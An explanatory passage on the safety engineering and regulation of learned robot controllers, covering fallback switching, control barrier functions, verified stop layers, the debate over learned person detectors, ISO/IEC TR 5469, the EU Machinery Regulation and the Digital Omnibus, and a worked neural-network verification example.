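A robot can't undo a bad movement, so it has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent an accident. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a set of states in which the fallback always has a safe action that keeps the robot inside the set. For the cart, a state consists of its speed and the free distance ahead, and the set contains every state in which the cart can stop within that distance. The switching rule also has to allow for the time between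 checks. If it runs ten times a second, the cart can move 15 cm between checks, so at top speed the rule has to override the learned policy about 1.7 m from the obstacle instead of 1.6 m.

Some designs switch to the fallback later. In the forest robot built by Cai and colleagues, it takes over only after the robot has left its defined set of safe states. The boundary of that set has to leave room for recovery, so the researchers put it 1.2 m from the nearest obstacle. Control returns to the learned policy as soon as the robot is back inside the set, so the robot can alternate between the two controllers if the policy repeats its mistake. To discourage this, the training reward includes a penalty whenever the fallback is active.

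### Limiting a command instead of replacing it

Braking to a standstill is an excessive response to a policy that is driving only slightly too fast. A control barrier function lets the safety layer reduce the speed just enough. Let d be the gap between the robot and an obstacle, and d0 the smallest gap the engineer allows. The remaining margin is

h = d − d0

and the robot is safe as long as h is not negative. The barrier condition lets the margin shrink, but only at a rate proportional to the margin that is left:

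dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If the robot drives straight at a stationary obstacle with speed v, the margin shrinks at exactly that speed, so dh/dt = −v. Substituting this into the condition gives

v ≤ α(d − d0)

Suppose α is 1 per second, d0 is 0.5 m and the obstacle is 1.5 m away. The speed limit is then 1.0 m/s, so the layer cuts a request for 1.5 m/s to that limit and passes a request for 0.8 m/s unchanged. The limit falls to 0.5 m/s at a gap of 1 m and to zero at 0.5 m. Even if the policy keeps requesting top speed, the margin beyond d0 shrinks to about 37% of its value each second and never reaches zero. When a robot can also steer, the condition applies to speed and turn rate together, and the software selects the permitted command closest to the one the policy requested.

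The derivation assumes that the robot's speed changes as soon as the command does, which the cart's can't. At the limit, the cart has to decelerate at αv, which is 1.5 m/s² at top speed, but its brakes can provide only 1 m/s². Lowering α to two-thirds would solve the braking problem, but the cart would then start to slow down 2.25 m before the minimum gap instead of 1.5 m. The engineer would still have to allow for the 0.3 s reaction time, for example by increasing d0 or basing the barrier on the stopping distance.

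A moving person makes the limit stricter. If someone walks towards the cart at speed w, the gap shrinks at v + w, and the limit becomes

v ≤ α(d − d0) − w

At a gap of 1.5 m and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the result is −0.6 m/s, so the cart would have to reverse to satisfy the condition. Reversing is safe only if the floor behind the cart is clear. The layer also needs an estimate of w, and the person may change direction. *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* (Strawn and Sokol, 2023) describes safe interaction with moving people and vehicles as a fundamental unsolved challenge, partly because the robot often doesn't know what they intend to do.

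### A verified stop for a nuclear inspection robot

Engineers can prove properties of a safety layer when it is small enough. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a very small one for the AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear storage areas. The robot's main controller consists of conventional, unverified navigation programs. A separate safety program receives the lidar readings, and its only rule is to request a stop if an obstacle comes within 5 cm. A third program, between the main controller and the wheels, normally forwards speed commands but replaces them with zero after a stop request. The same arrangement would work with a learned policy, because the safety program doesn't depend on how the main controller chooses its commands.

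The researchers used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to prove that whenever the safety program records that the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. For the program that relays commands to the wheels, they wrote a simplified model of the code and proved that the model outputs zero speed after every stop request and otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

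The first proof offers only a limited guarantee. The word "eventually" sets no deadline, because the model checker can't express one. A deadline matters at a distance of 5 cm, because a machine with the cart's brakes and reaction time could stop within that distance only from speeds below 0.14 m/s. The safety program also records the robot as stopped immediately after sending the stop command, so the proved property would hold even if the wheels kept turning. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that the proof ignores perception errors, message delays and uncertainty in the motors. In their prototype, the safety program and the main controller share one lidar and one computer, so a failure in either part can disable both programs. The researchers plan to use separate hardware in a final version.

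In tests, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its start. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels into its path, and it stopped every time an obstacle came too close. In a simulated nuclear store, the safety program intervened so often that the researchers had to adjust the main planner so that it avoided routes through unsafe areas. The safety program still intervened several times after that change. The researchers don't state the number of trials, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

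The researchers point out that a simple hardware switch could do the same job. They chose software because they want later versions to do more than stop the robot, such as driving it back to a door.

### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

A layer that ignores everything the learned component produces is easy to reason about, but it often stops the robot needlessly. Bansal and colleagues' starting point is an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which adds a hand-written obstacle detector to a self-driving car. The detector groups lidar points into objects, and a mathematical analysis shows that it always finds an obstacle of height y at distance x if

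y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the detector's settings. Low objects are therefore certain to be found only at short range, and the car must drive slowly enough to stop within that range. Suppose a similar detector on the warehouse cart had k = 0.05 and b = 0.1 m. It would be certain to find a box 30 cm high from 4 m away, but one 15 cm high only from 1 m, which would limit the cart to just under 1.15 m/s.

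If the learned driver misses an obstacle that this detector finds, the car brakes to a full stop. The detector has no information about lanes, so the car also stops for objects beside its lane.

Bansal and colleagues change this by letting the two layers exchange information. When the learned driver proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer first sends it the obstacle's position and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and brakes if it doesn't. This keeps the original guarantee, because the car only carries out the fallback or an action that has passed the check.

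Passing information from the learned component to the safety layer is harder to justify than the reverse, and safety standards normally prohibit it. If the safety layer relies on a learned output, an error in that output may disable the protection. The researchers therefore trace which functions supply data to which others and derive the conditions under which the safety layer may use a learned function.

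| Learned function | Connection to the learned obstacle detector | May the safety layer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lane detection | neither supplies data to the other | yes |
| Preparation of sensor data | supplies the obstacle detector | no, because one error could disable both obstacle detectors |
| Planning | receives data from the obstacle detector | not allowed, because it creates a loop that the proof doesn't cover |

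With lane information, the car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything farther away. The same conditions would rule out letting the warehouse cart's scanner ignore objects that the network has labelled as pallets, because the scanner is there to protect people when that label is wrong.

The researchers ran each design ten times in a driving simulator. To make the learned driver act as if it had not seen a stationary obstacle, they replayed the commands it had given on an empty road.

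| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lane information added | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The car did not hit the obstacle beside the lane with any design. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car did not complete the route with either safety design, because the simulation ended once it had braked to a stop. The learned driver in these tests couldn't replan on request, so the researchers tested that feature separately with another planner in another simulator, where the car finished 29 of 39 routes. They have not yet tested both features together in one vehicle, and they assume stationary obstacles and working sensors throughout.

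The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in lane detection. Bansal and colleagues compare this to assuming that the brakes work, since a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway. But the comparison overlooks a new way to crash. If lane detection places an obstacle in the next lane when it is really straight ahead, the safety layer may only release the throttle. The paper's own formulas show the cost when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together:

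Perception Simplex: P(failure) = f₁

With lane information: P(failure) = f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

Here f₁ is the chance that a lane error makes the car's plan unsafe, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that a lane error also misleads the safety layer. If f₁ is 0.2 and the other two are 0.5, lane information raises the probability of failure from 20% to 40%. The learned driver alone would fail 60% of the time. The researchers call the added risk marginal, but that depends on these values and on how often both functions fail at once. Lane and obstacle detection don't use each other's results, but they share sensors, so low sun could disturb both.

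### Hazards that a distance sensor misses

A safety layer can respond only to what it senses. A scanner that measures distances in a single plane near the floor can miss a shelf or a raised fork above that plane. It also detects nothing unusual at the top of a staircase, where the floor drops away but the protective field stays empty.

Safety cameras that measure distance cover a volume instead of a plane, but they also have gaps. SICK's *Operating Instructions safeVisionary2* (2024), the manual for one such camera, requires the bottom of the protective field to be no more than 20 cm above the floor to cover people lying down. Strong spotlights or retroreflectors can impair detection, and the camera may miss a person standing between the end of the field and a wall. For an unmonitored gap directly in front of the vehicle, the manual recommends measures that include a warning signal before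 the vehicle sets off and a speed limit of 0.3 m/s.

Which gaps matter depends on where the robot operates. The standard for driverless trucks doesn't cover the additional hazards of public areas, so a cart that meets it in a warehouse isn't automatically safe in a hospital corridor. BSI's *Safety of machinery*, a standard for sensors that protect people, notes that public use can also require detecting wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. The pole of an infusion stand is a much smaller target than a leg.

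A scanner also can't detect hazards that depend on meaning, such as a blocked fire exit. Engineers can turn some of these into geometric rules, for instance by marking a zone on the map where the cart may not stop. The safety layer then depends on the cart's estimate of its position, which needs the same scrutiny as the scanner. Where no geometric rule exists, engineers may want to use learned person detection as a safety device or add a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs, but both reintroduce software that is hard to check.

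### The cost of unnecessary stops

A scanner can intervene often, as it did with Idealworks' learned policies on the obstacle course. If the cart made 30 unnecessary ten-second stops an hour, it would stand idle for five minutes of every hour.

Some stops result from dust or vibration. By default, a safety scanner triggers a stop only after detecting an object on two successive rotations, and engineers can raise that number to filter out more false alarms. As with the person detector, each extra detection delays braking. If one rotation takes 0.04 s, each extra detection requires the cart's field to grow by 6 cm, and a larger field is more likely to include harmless objects. SICK therefore recommends keeping the field as small as the stopping distance allows and shortening the reaction time of the whole system.

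Frequent unwanted stops also give workers an incentive to bypass a safety device, DGUV warns. In its studies of fixed machines, cautious workers kept an extra distance from the protected zone, while others took the shortest route and accepted that they would sometimes trigger a stop, if the delay was short. Fitting the zone closely to the actual hazard reduced the conflict, and floor markings combined with warning areas helped people stay out of it. Engineers should therefore treat a high rate of false stops as a safety problem.

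### Choosing a safe state when stopping is dangerous

So far the fallback has mostly been to stop, which is suitable for a cart in an open aisle. But Benjumea and colleagues caution that even their inspection robot isn't necessarily safe once it has stopped, since it may be standing in a hazardous place. To choose a better fallback, an engineer has to consider what stopping would do in each situation and which parts of the robot must still work to avoid it. The analysis might begin like this:

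| Situation | Danger of stopping at once | Alternative | Parts that must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart in an open aisle | little | none needed | brakes |
| Cart in front of a fire exit | blocks an escape route | roll slowly to the next clear spot | brakes, motors, scanner, position estimate |
| Inspection robot in a hazardous area | exposes the robot and whoever retrieves it | return to the door | motors, scanner, position estimate |
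| Four-legged robot on level ground | falls if the motors lose power | lie down, then switch off | leg motors, joint sensors |
| Four-legged robot on stairs | falls and may hit someone below | continue to the landing | leg motors, joint sensors, balance control, terrain sensing |

The alternatives in the lower rows require more working parts, any of which can fail, so the robot also needs a fallback. If a cart's scanner has failed, it is safer for the cart to stop where it is and alert a person than to roll away from the fire exit, because it may hit someone on the way.

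A legged robot needs a fallback that keeps it balanced. In their forest experiments, Cai and colleagues counted a state as safe only if the robot's body height was between 15 and 45 cm. The non-learning fallback plans a collision-free path and uses a physics-based model of the robot to keep it upright. The fallback issues commands 200 times a second, ten times as often as the learned policy, and runs on a different processor of the same onboard computer.

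The researchers compared their system with three earlier designs that also had a fallback. Each controlled the robot on 20 trips along a forest path with loose stones while its policy was still learning. With the new system, the robot never lost its balance or hit anything, and it completed 19 trips. With each of the earlier designs, it lost its balance on six or seven trips and collided on two to four. A fallback controller alone therefore does not guarantee safety, because it also has to work on the ground where it takes over. Twenty trips are too few to show that the new system is safe enough to work near people.

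Engineers also have to test the transition to the safe state, which may begin at any moment. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping a robot halfway through an action can create new risks. He recommends defining approved end states in advance, withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments, and comparing its behaviour with the approved plan. Engineers should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors. For the cart, they could interrupt a few hundred trips and note whether it ever stopped in front of the fire exit. For a legged robot, some interruptions should come when it is on a staircase with one foot in the air.

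## Deciding whether a learned component may be the safety device

A laser scanner stops the warehouse cart for anything in its protective field, whether a worker or a sheet of cardboard. A network that recognises people could slow the cart only when someone is near and let it drive faster the rest of the time, but a worker's safety would then depend partly on the network. Robot makers and sellers disagree about whether to allow this. It is also a legal question in the European Union, because a new machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

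### Keeping learning out of the safety function

Michael Bearman, chief legal and safety officer of the warehouse-robot company Vecna Robotics, argues in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (July 2026) that the safety system should be strictly separate from the AI. He accepts that AI helps robots navigate, learn from repeated trips and avoid congestion. But he says the system that stops a robot before it reaches a worker should follow defined logic that engineers can verify, and should keep working when the navigation software misreads the scene or fails.

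Bearman's main reason is that nobody fully understands how a learned system will behave in every situation, and many unusual situations arise in warehouses, such as a misplaced ladder, changing light or a worker wearing headphones. After an accident, investigators may also be unable to explain the system's decision. He compares the problem to a chatbot that confidently invents an answer, but the same unpredictability in a 3,000-pound (about 1,400 kg) vehicle can injure someone.

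This argument combines two requirements, that the safety function not depend on the navigation software and that it not be learned. A second network with its own camera, computer and connection to the brakes could meet the first requirement but not the second. Bearman points out that a high performance level requires the safety system to work whether or not the navigation model is right, which supports only the first requirement.

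A better argument for the second demand is that engineers can describe a scanner's blind spots in advance and cover them with another sensor or a lower speed, but they can't list every posture and type of clothing that will cause a network to miss a person.

The one accident Bearman describes has little to do with either demand. In 2018 a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. According to Bearman, the robot did exactly what its designers intended, but the safety system had never accounted for the robot's cargo. Neither a scanner nor a person detector would have prevented this. The accident supports assessing the hazards of each site, which Bearman also recommends.

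### Recognising people so that robots can work closer to them

FORT Robotics, which sells safety products for robots, makes the opposing case. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *The Rise of Human-Robot Interaction* presents models that detect people as the basis of the next generation of warehouse safety, and argues that safety should never reduce performance. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nobody’s Perfect* (2026) makes a related argument about human-driven forklifts. It says that busy sites overload drivers' attention, so a warning system needs computer vision to separate real danger to pedestrians from background noise.

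Recognising people could shorten the cart's trips. Its 1.6 m protective field is long enough to protect a person who keeps walking towards the cart only if the cart drives at 0.5 m/s. If the cart had no person detector, a cautious engineer might therefore limit it to that speed everywhere, and a 60 m trip would take two minutes. With a detector, the cart could drive at 1.5 m/s and slow to 0.5 m/s near people. If people were near it for a tenth of the route, the trip would take about 48 seconds.

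The detector would have to recognise a walking person from about 5.1 m away. The cart needs 1.3 s to react and slow down. In that time it travels 1.45 m and the person walks 2.1 m, and the remaining 1.6 m is the protective field. If the detector misses someone who keeps walking, the scanner can't stop the cart in time, but it can still stop it for a kneeling worker who stays still.

Whether the detector counts as a safety device in this design depends on the risk assessment. Suppose the engineer judged 1.5 m/s acceptable with the scanner alone, because trained adults stand still when a cart approaches. The detector then provides extra protection, and if it fails, the cart is as safe as it would be with the scanner alone. But if 1.5 m/s is acceptable only because the detector slows the cart, the detector is a safety device, even though its software is the same.

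A bolder design would let the detector shorten or switch off the protective field around objects it labels as pallets, so a wrong label would also reduce or remove the scanner's protection. Much of the disagreement between the two camps concerns designs like this, in which the network can weaken another safeguard, and Bearman's case is strongest there.

FORT's other proposal, described in Food Logistics' *Context-Aware Safety*, needs less learning than the first. It would give robots the kinds of rules a warehouse gives its workers, such as a maximum speed, a maximum load and the correct use of attachments. People can write and check these rules. Learning is necessary only where a rule depends on something ordinary sensors can't establish, such as whether the object ahead is a person.

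### Three uses of AI in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report that provides terms for discussing this dispute by distinguishing three uses of AI. AI can be part of a safety function, as when a network decides that the cart must stop. AI can also control equipment while conventional safety functions protect people from it, as when a scanner protects people from a cart driven by a learned policy. Finally, engineers can use AI to design or develop a safety function that then runs without AI.

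The report also gives an example classification by "usage level", which depends on how the AI could affect safety. The cart examples are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | a network decides when to stop for a person |
| A2 | part of the safety system, but makes no such decisions | a network warns that the scanner's window is getting dirty |
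| B1 and B2 | used only during development | a network suggests the size of the protective field |
| C | outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | a driving policy changes how often the scanner has to stop the cart |
| D | outside the safety function and sufficiently separated from it | a network on another computer counts stock |

Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. The detector that slows the cart is therefore at level C if the scanner alone makes 1.5 m/s acceptable, and at A1 if it doesn't. Bearman would permit the detector at level C but forbid it at A1. An engineer who claims level C should be able to switch the detector off without having to change the cart's speed limit.

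The second part of the classification is the type of technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review using existing functional-safety standards. A simple model based on a known physical relationship may qualify, because engineers can show that it is transparent and sufficiently complete. ISO/IEC notes that this is hard to show when there is no scientific model of the underlying behaviour, as with a network that recognises people.

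TR 5469 describes methods and problems but sets no requirements that a detector could pass or fail.

### What a certificate covers

A supplier can certify the computer that runs a network, the circuit that cuts power to the wheels, or the network's ability to find people, and a certificate for one does not cover the others. Buyers therefore have to ask which part is certified, whether they are considering Agility's humanoid robot Digit 5, Nvidia's safety platform Halos for Robotics or Jungheinrich's forklifts that detect people.

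A detector's rate of dangerous misses can be much higher than the certified failure rate of the computer it runs on. If the cart's computer is certified to performance level d, the certificate covers faults in the computer but not insufficiencies in the network, such as its failure to detect the rare posture that led to 2,000 dangerous misses per million hours in the earlier example.

Engineers can also avoid the dispute by using a better distance sensor, such as Sonair's certified ultrasonic sensor. Sound travels at about 343 m/s in air, so an echo from an object 1.6 m away returns after about 9 milliseconds. The sensor can find the echo's direction by comparing when it arrives at several microphones. If two microphones are 1 cm apart and the echo comes from 30 degrees to one side, it reaches one about 15 microseconds before the other.

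Neither calculation requires a trained network, so engineers can check an ultrasonic safety function much as they check a laser scanner. If a manufacturer adds learned software to classify the echoes, they must also check whether the decision to stop depends on it. Ultrasound can cover a volume instead of a single plane, which helps it detect overhanging objects. But a measured distance isn't enough to distinguish a worker from a pallet, so the sensor does little to enable the closer cooperation that FORT wants.

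### Standards for trucks, mobile robots and robots that balance

The cart's safety standard is still the 2023 edition of ISO 3691-4. General functional safety standards offer little help with a learned detector. According to ISO/IEC, the mature ones don't address AI, and some explicitly forbid it. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on functional insufficiencies, does include AI-related content.

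ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440 to succeed TR 5469. As a technical specification, it will be able to set requirements. Its third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples of application, which engineers particularly need. Comments on the committee draft of this part closed on 11 April 2026, and this early version can still change considerably.

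Standards for robots that have to balance are even less mature. ISO has begun work on one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that stay upright through active control. Bearman expects it to take years before humanoids have safety standards comparable to those for wheeled warehouse robots, and notes that many humanoids in pilot programmes are controlled entirely by AI. A humanoid that loses power may fall next to a worker or across an exit, and at up to 150 pounds (68 kg) it is hard to move. Separating the safety function from the AI doesn't solve this, because the safety function still needs working motors to keep the robot upright.

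### Who has to assess a learned safety device in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It covers warehouse carts and most other working robots. It excludes driverless cars, which have their own legislation, and robots built for temporary research use in laboratories. Its definition of a safety component includes software.

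Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The regulation makes exceptions for the categories in its Annex I, some of which require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Part A of the annex includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". For the cart and its sensors, the rules work out roughly as follows:

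| Product | Place in Annex I | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evolving safety component, sold separately | Part A, point 5 | a notified body |
| Self-evolving safety system built into a cart | Part A, point 6 | a notified body, for that system only |
| Other device that detects people, such as a laser scanner | Part B, point 15 | the manufacturer if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement, otherwise a notified body |
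| Cart without a self-evolving safety system | not listed | the manufacturer |

Harmonised standards are European standards that manufacturers can follow to show that they meet the law. A product category with a serious potential risk belongs in Part A if, for example, such standards are lacking or existing risk assessment methods are uncertain for a new technology. The European Commission can move a category to Part B, so outside assessment of learned safety devices may not always be compulsory.

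A notified body can carry out the assessment by examining a sample of the design, approving the manufacturer's whole quality system, or checking a single machine. The regulation therefore does not ban learned safety devices, and is less strict than Bearman on this point. But the notified body will have to decide what evidence is enough without a detailed standard.

### Limits on what the robot may do

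The regulation's Annex III contains the technical requirements. One group applies to control systems that have self-evolving behaviour or logic and operate with varying levels of autonomy. These systems must not cause a machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The limit on movement is easy to apply to the cart, since an engineer can draw the permitted area on a map and check the cart's position. AGIBOT's cleaning robot would have broken such a limit when it wandered out of the shop. The limit on tasks is harder to apply because, if a robot's task is "clearing tables", it is unclear whether throwing away a customer's food is outside the task or a mistake within it. A manufacturer that sells a robot to follow any instruction a user gives has hardly defined a task, so the rule is easier to apply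 to robots with approved lists of tasks and destinations.

The same systems must record data about the safety-related decisions of their software, and the data must remain available for a year. At 36,000 frames an hour and 5,000 working hours a year, the cart's detector makes 180 million decisions annually. Storing a time, a score and a command for each decision would take 18 gigabytes, at 100 bytes per decision. Storing every image at 100 kilobytes would take 18 terabytes. The regulation doesn't specify how detailed the data has to be, but scores alone would not be enough to explain why the detector missed someone.

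The records are available only to national authorities that make a reasoned request, and only to show that the machine meets the requirements. The regulation doesn't give an injured worker or a union representative access to them.

Other requirements apply to all control systems. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Logs of interventions and of new versions of safety software must be available for five years. The regulation also requires that errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations. No person detector could guarantee this if the requirement were read literally. But under the regulation's general principles, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the machine must come as close to it as possible.

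### The supervisor and the area around the robot

Depending on the risk assessment, an autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or both. Detection devices allow robots to work without fences. They don't have to tell a person from a pallet, so a scanner that stops the robot for any obstacle may be enough.

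The regulation also requires, "where relevant", a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information and alerts from the machine and give it a few orders. The person need not watch all the time, but the machine must not be able to operate if the function isn't active. If the warehouse's wireless network fails, the carts may therefore have to stop even though their scanners and brakes still work.

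The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position and state, and only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. Steering a cart around a pallet by remote control so that it can finish its delivery goes beyond these actions, and the separate requirements for remote-controlled machines may apply. The machine's control system must carry out the safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders. A company therefore can't rely on a supervisor in a control room to make up for a weak person detector.

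### Does a network that has stopped learning still evolve?

Most networks in robots stop learning before the robot goes on sale. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the rules cover these frozen networks or only software that keeps changing during use. Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, considers this ambiguity critical because the vast majority of deployed AI systems are frozen.

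Pierrick Balaire, who wrote Intertek's article, argues that the rules cover frozen networks because the system's behaviour came from learning, which makes it unpredictable. A frozen network still responds to situations that nobody programmed. On this reading, the rules apply to pre-trained image classifiers and to policies trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. Balaire refers to research and expert interpretations without naming any, and Intertek sells AI assurance services, so it would gain business from a broad reading.

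The regulation's wording gives some support to each side. Manufacturers must consider hazards that could arise during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests changes after the sale. ISO/IEC also treats continued learning as a special problem, because software that keeps learning, unlike a frozen detector, gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

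On the other hand, the regulation already forbids a machine to change its own rules in ways that could create a hazard, so few manufacturers would sell a safety device that rewrites itself. A category limited to such devices would be almost empty, and it would leave out the frozen detectors that manufacturers want to use. This makes the broad reading plausible, although "self-evolving" does not naturally describe software that never changes.

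The practical effect depends on how the manufacturer sells the detector. A detector sold separately as a device for detecting people is in Part B even on the narrow reading. Its manufacturer could avoid assessment by a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that none yet exist for AI under the regulation. The detector would therefore need that assessment on either reading.

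The choice of reading matters much more for a detector built into the cart. The broad reading requires a notified body to assess it. On the narrow reading, the cart isn't listed in Annex I, so its manufacturer could assess the detector without a notified body. That reading would also exempt a frozen network from the one-year records and the limits on task and movement space. If the manufacturer wrongly chooses the broad reading, it will have spent time and fees on an unnecessary assessment, but if it wrongly chooses the narrow one, it will have sold carts without a compulsory assessment.

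Official guidance hasn't settled the question. In April 2026 the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* confirmed that its planned guide to the regulation would be non-binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 11 November, ten weeks before the regulation applies, the expert group had approved chapters on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. At that point the editors had not fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions and were still working on those about autonomous mobile machines.

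Four European industry associations, including those for construction equipment and material handling, asked for a delay of at least 24 months to the AI categories because their meaning was unclear, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected in November 2025 that outside assessment is crucial for machines whose safety depends on AI. In early 2026 the industry associations dropped the request without giving a reason and asked only for a delay to the cybersecurity rules.

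A certificate issued under the old directive stays valid until it expires. But if a product has to meet new AI requirements, the manufacturer needs a supplementary assessment of that part, according to the European Commission's minutes.

### How the Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's main rules

The EU's AI Act has a second set of requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, covering matters such as training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Until 2026, a learned safety component in a machine was due to fall under both laws. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from direct application of the high-risk requirements.

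Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, these must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

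Lawmakers wanted to avoid "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". According to EUROGIP, a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the AI Act still applies to other products, such as lifts and toys, but that its requirements can be limited where the sector's own law already has similar ones.

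The unions object that this replaces known rules with rules not yet written. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, set out the ETUC's position with an imaginary accident. A forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the emergency brake doesn't engage. The driver stops just in time, but there is no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create a protection missing from the law. They want the Commission to act well before the deadline.

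They also write that the Machinery Regulation currently has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. That is true of training data, for example, but the regulation does require outside assessment and decision records for self-evolving safety systems. The forklift in their example would have to keep such a record only if its network counts as self-evolving. A national authority could then request the record, but the driver could not.

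The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations, and the 2028 deadline for machinery matches the new date. Keeping machinery under the Act would therefore not have applied those obligations any sooner unless lawmakers had also dropped the postponement. The unions' stronger point is that the Act's requirements would have taken effect automatically, whereas the new ones depend on the Commission writing them in time and in full.

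The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. This definition still matters for machinery because the future requirements will cover only AI that the Act classifies as high-risk. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The definition excludes systems intended solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) describe the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published in May before the new definition became law.

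An emergency brake that responds to people clearly has a safety purpose. A manufacturer might describe a similar camera system as driver assistance, even though drivers may come to rely on it in the same way. Ståhl and Romani fear that any further narrowing could exclude even AI-supported braking.

### Rules in China and the United States

China divides its national standards into mandatory ones, marked GB, and recommended ones, marked GB/T. A manufacturer that wants to sell the cart in China therefore has to check whether each robot standard is mandatory, as well as its content.

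The United States has no general law that requires outside assessment of learned safety devices in machines. Employers have a legal duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and voluntary standards describe how to do so. R15.08 is the main standard for industrial mobile robots. According to SupplyChainBrain, the standard's three parts are addressed to manufacturers, the integrators who install robots, and users. According to Bearman, the second part requires a risk assessment of each site before installation and extends that duty to warehouse operators.

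Such an assessment covers potholes, uneven floors, overhead obstructions and narrow passages. Bearman warns that a checklist made for a new building is worthless in a 40-year-old distribution centre with mixed flooring and irregularly placed columns. For a cart with a learned person detector, the assessment would also have to record how often people kneel where the cart operates.

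## Proving properties of a neural network

Bearman objected to learned safety devices mainly because nobody fully understands how they will behave in every situation. Formal verification can remove part of this uncertainty. An engineer specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the network meets the condition for every input in the set. The set can contain infinitely many inputs, so testing could not cover them all. If the condition doesn't hold, the verifier may find a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the condition.

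### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny network sets the warehouse cart's speed y from two scaled sensor readings, x1 and x2:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.6)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged. The engineer wants to prove that the network never outputs a command for the cart to reverse (y < 0) when x1 is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 is between 0.1 and 0.3.

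The fastest method is interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lower and an upper bound at each step. Here x1 − x2 lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The sum x1 + x2 − 0.6 lies between −0.1 and 0.3, which ReLU turns into 0 to 0.3. The method therefore gives y a lower bound of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 and an upper bound of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. This range includes negative speeds, so the proof fails. But the cart could never receive −0.2, because x1 would have to be 0.4 in one part of the formula and 0.6 in the other.

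An exact method splits the problem into two cases according to the sign of the second ReLU's input, x1 + x2 − 0.6. If this input is negative or zero, the second term is zero and y = x1 − x2, which is between 0.2 and 0.4 for these inputs. If the ReLU's input is positive, x1 cancels out and y = 0.6 − 2 × x2, which is between 0 and 0.4. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 0.4, which proves that y is never negative.

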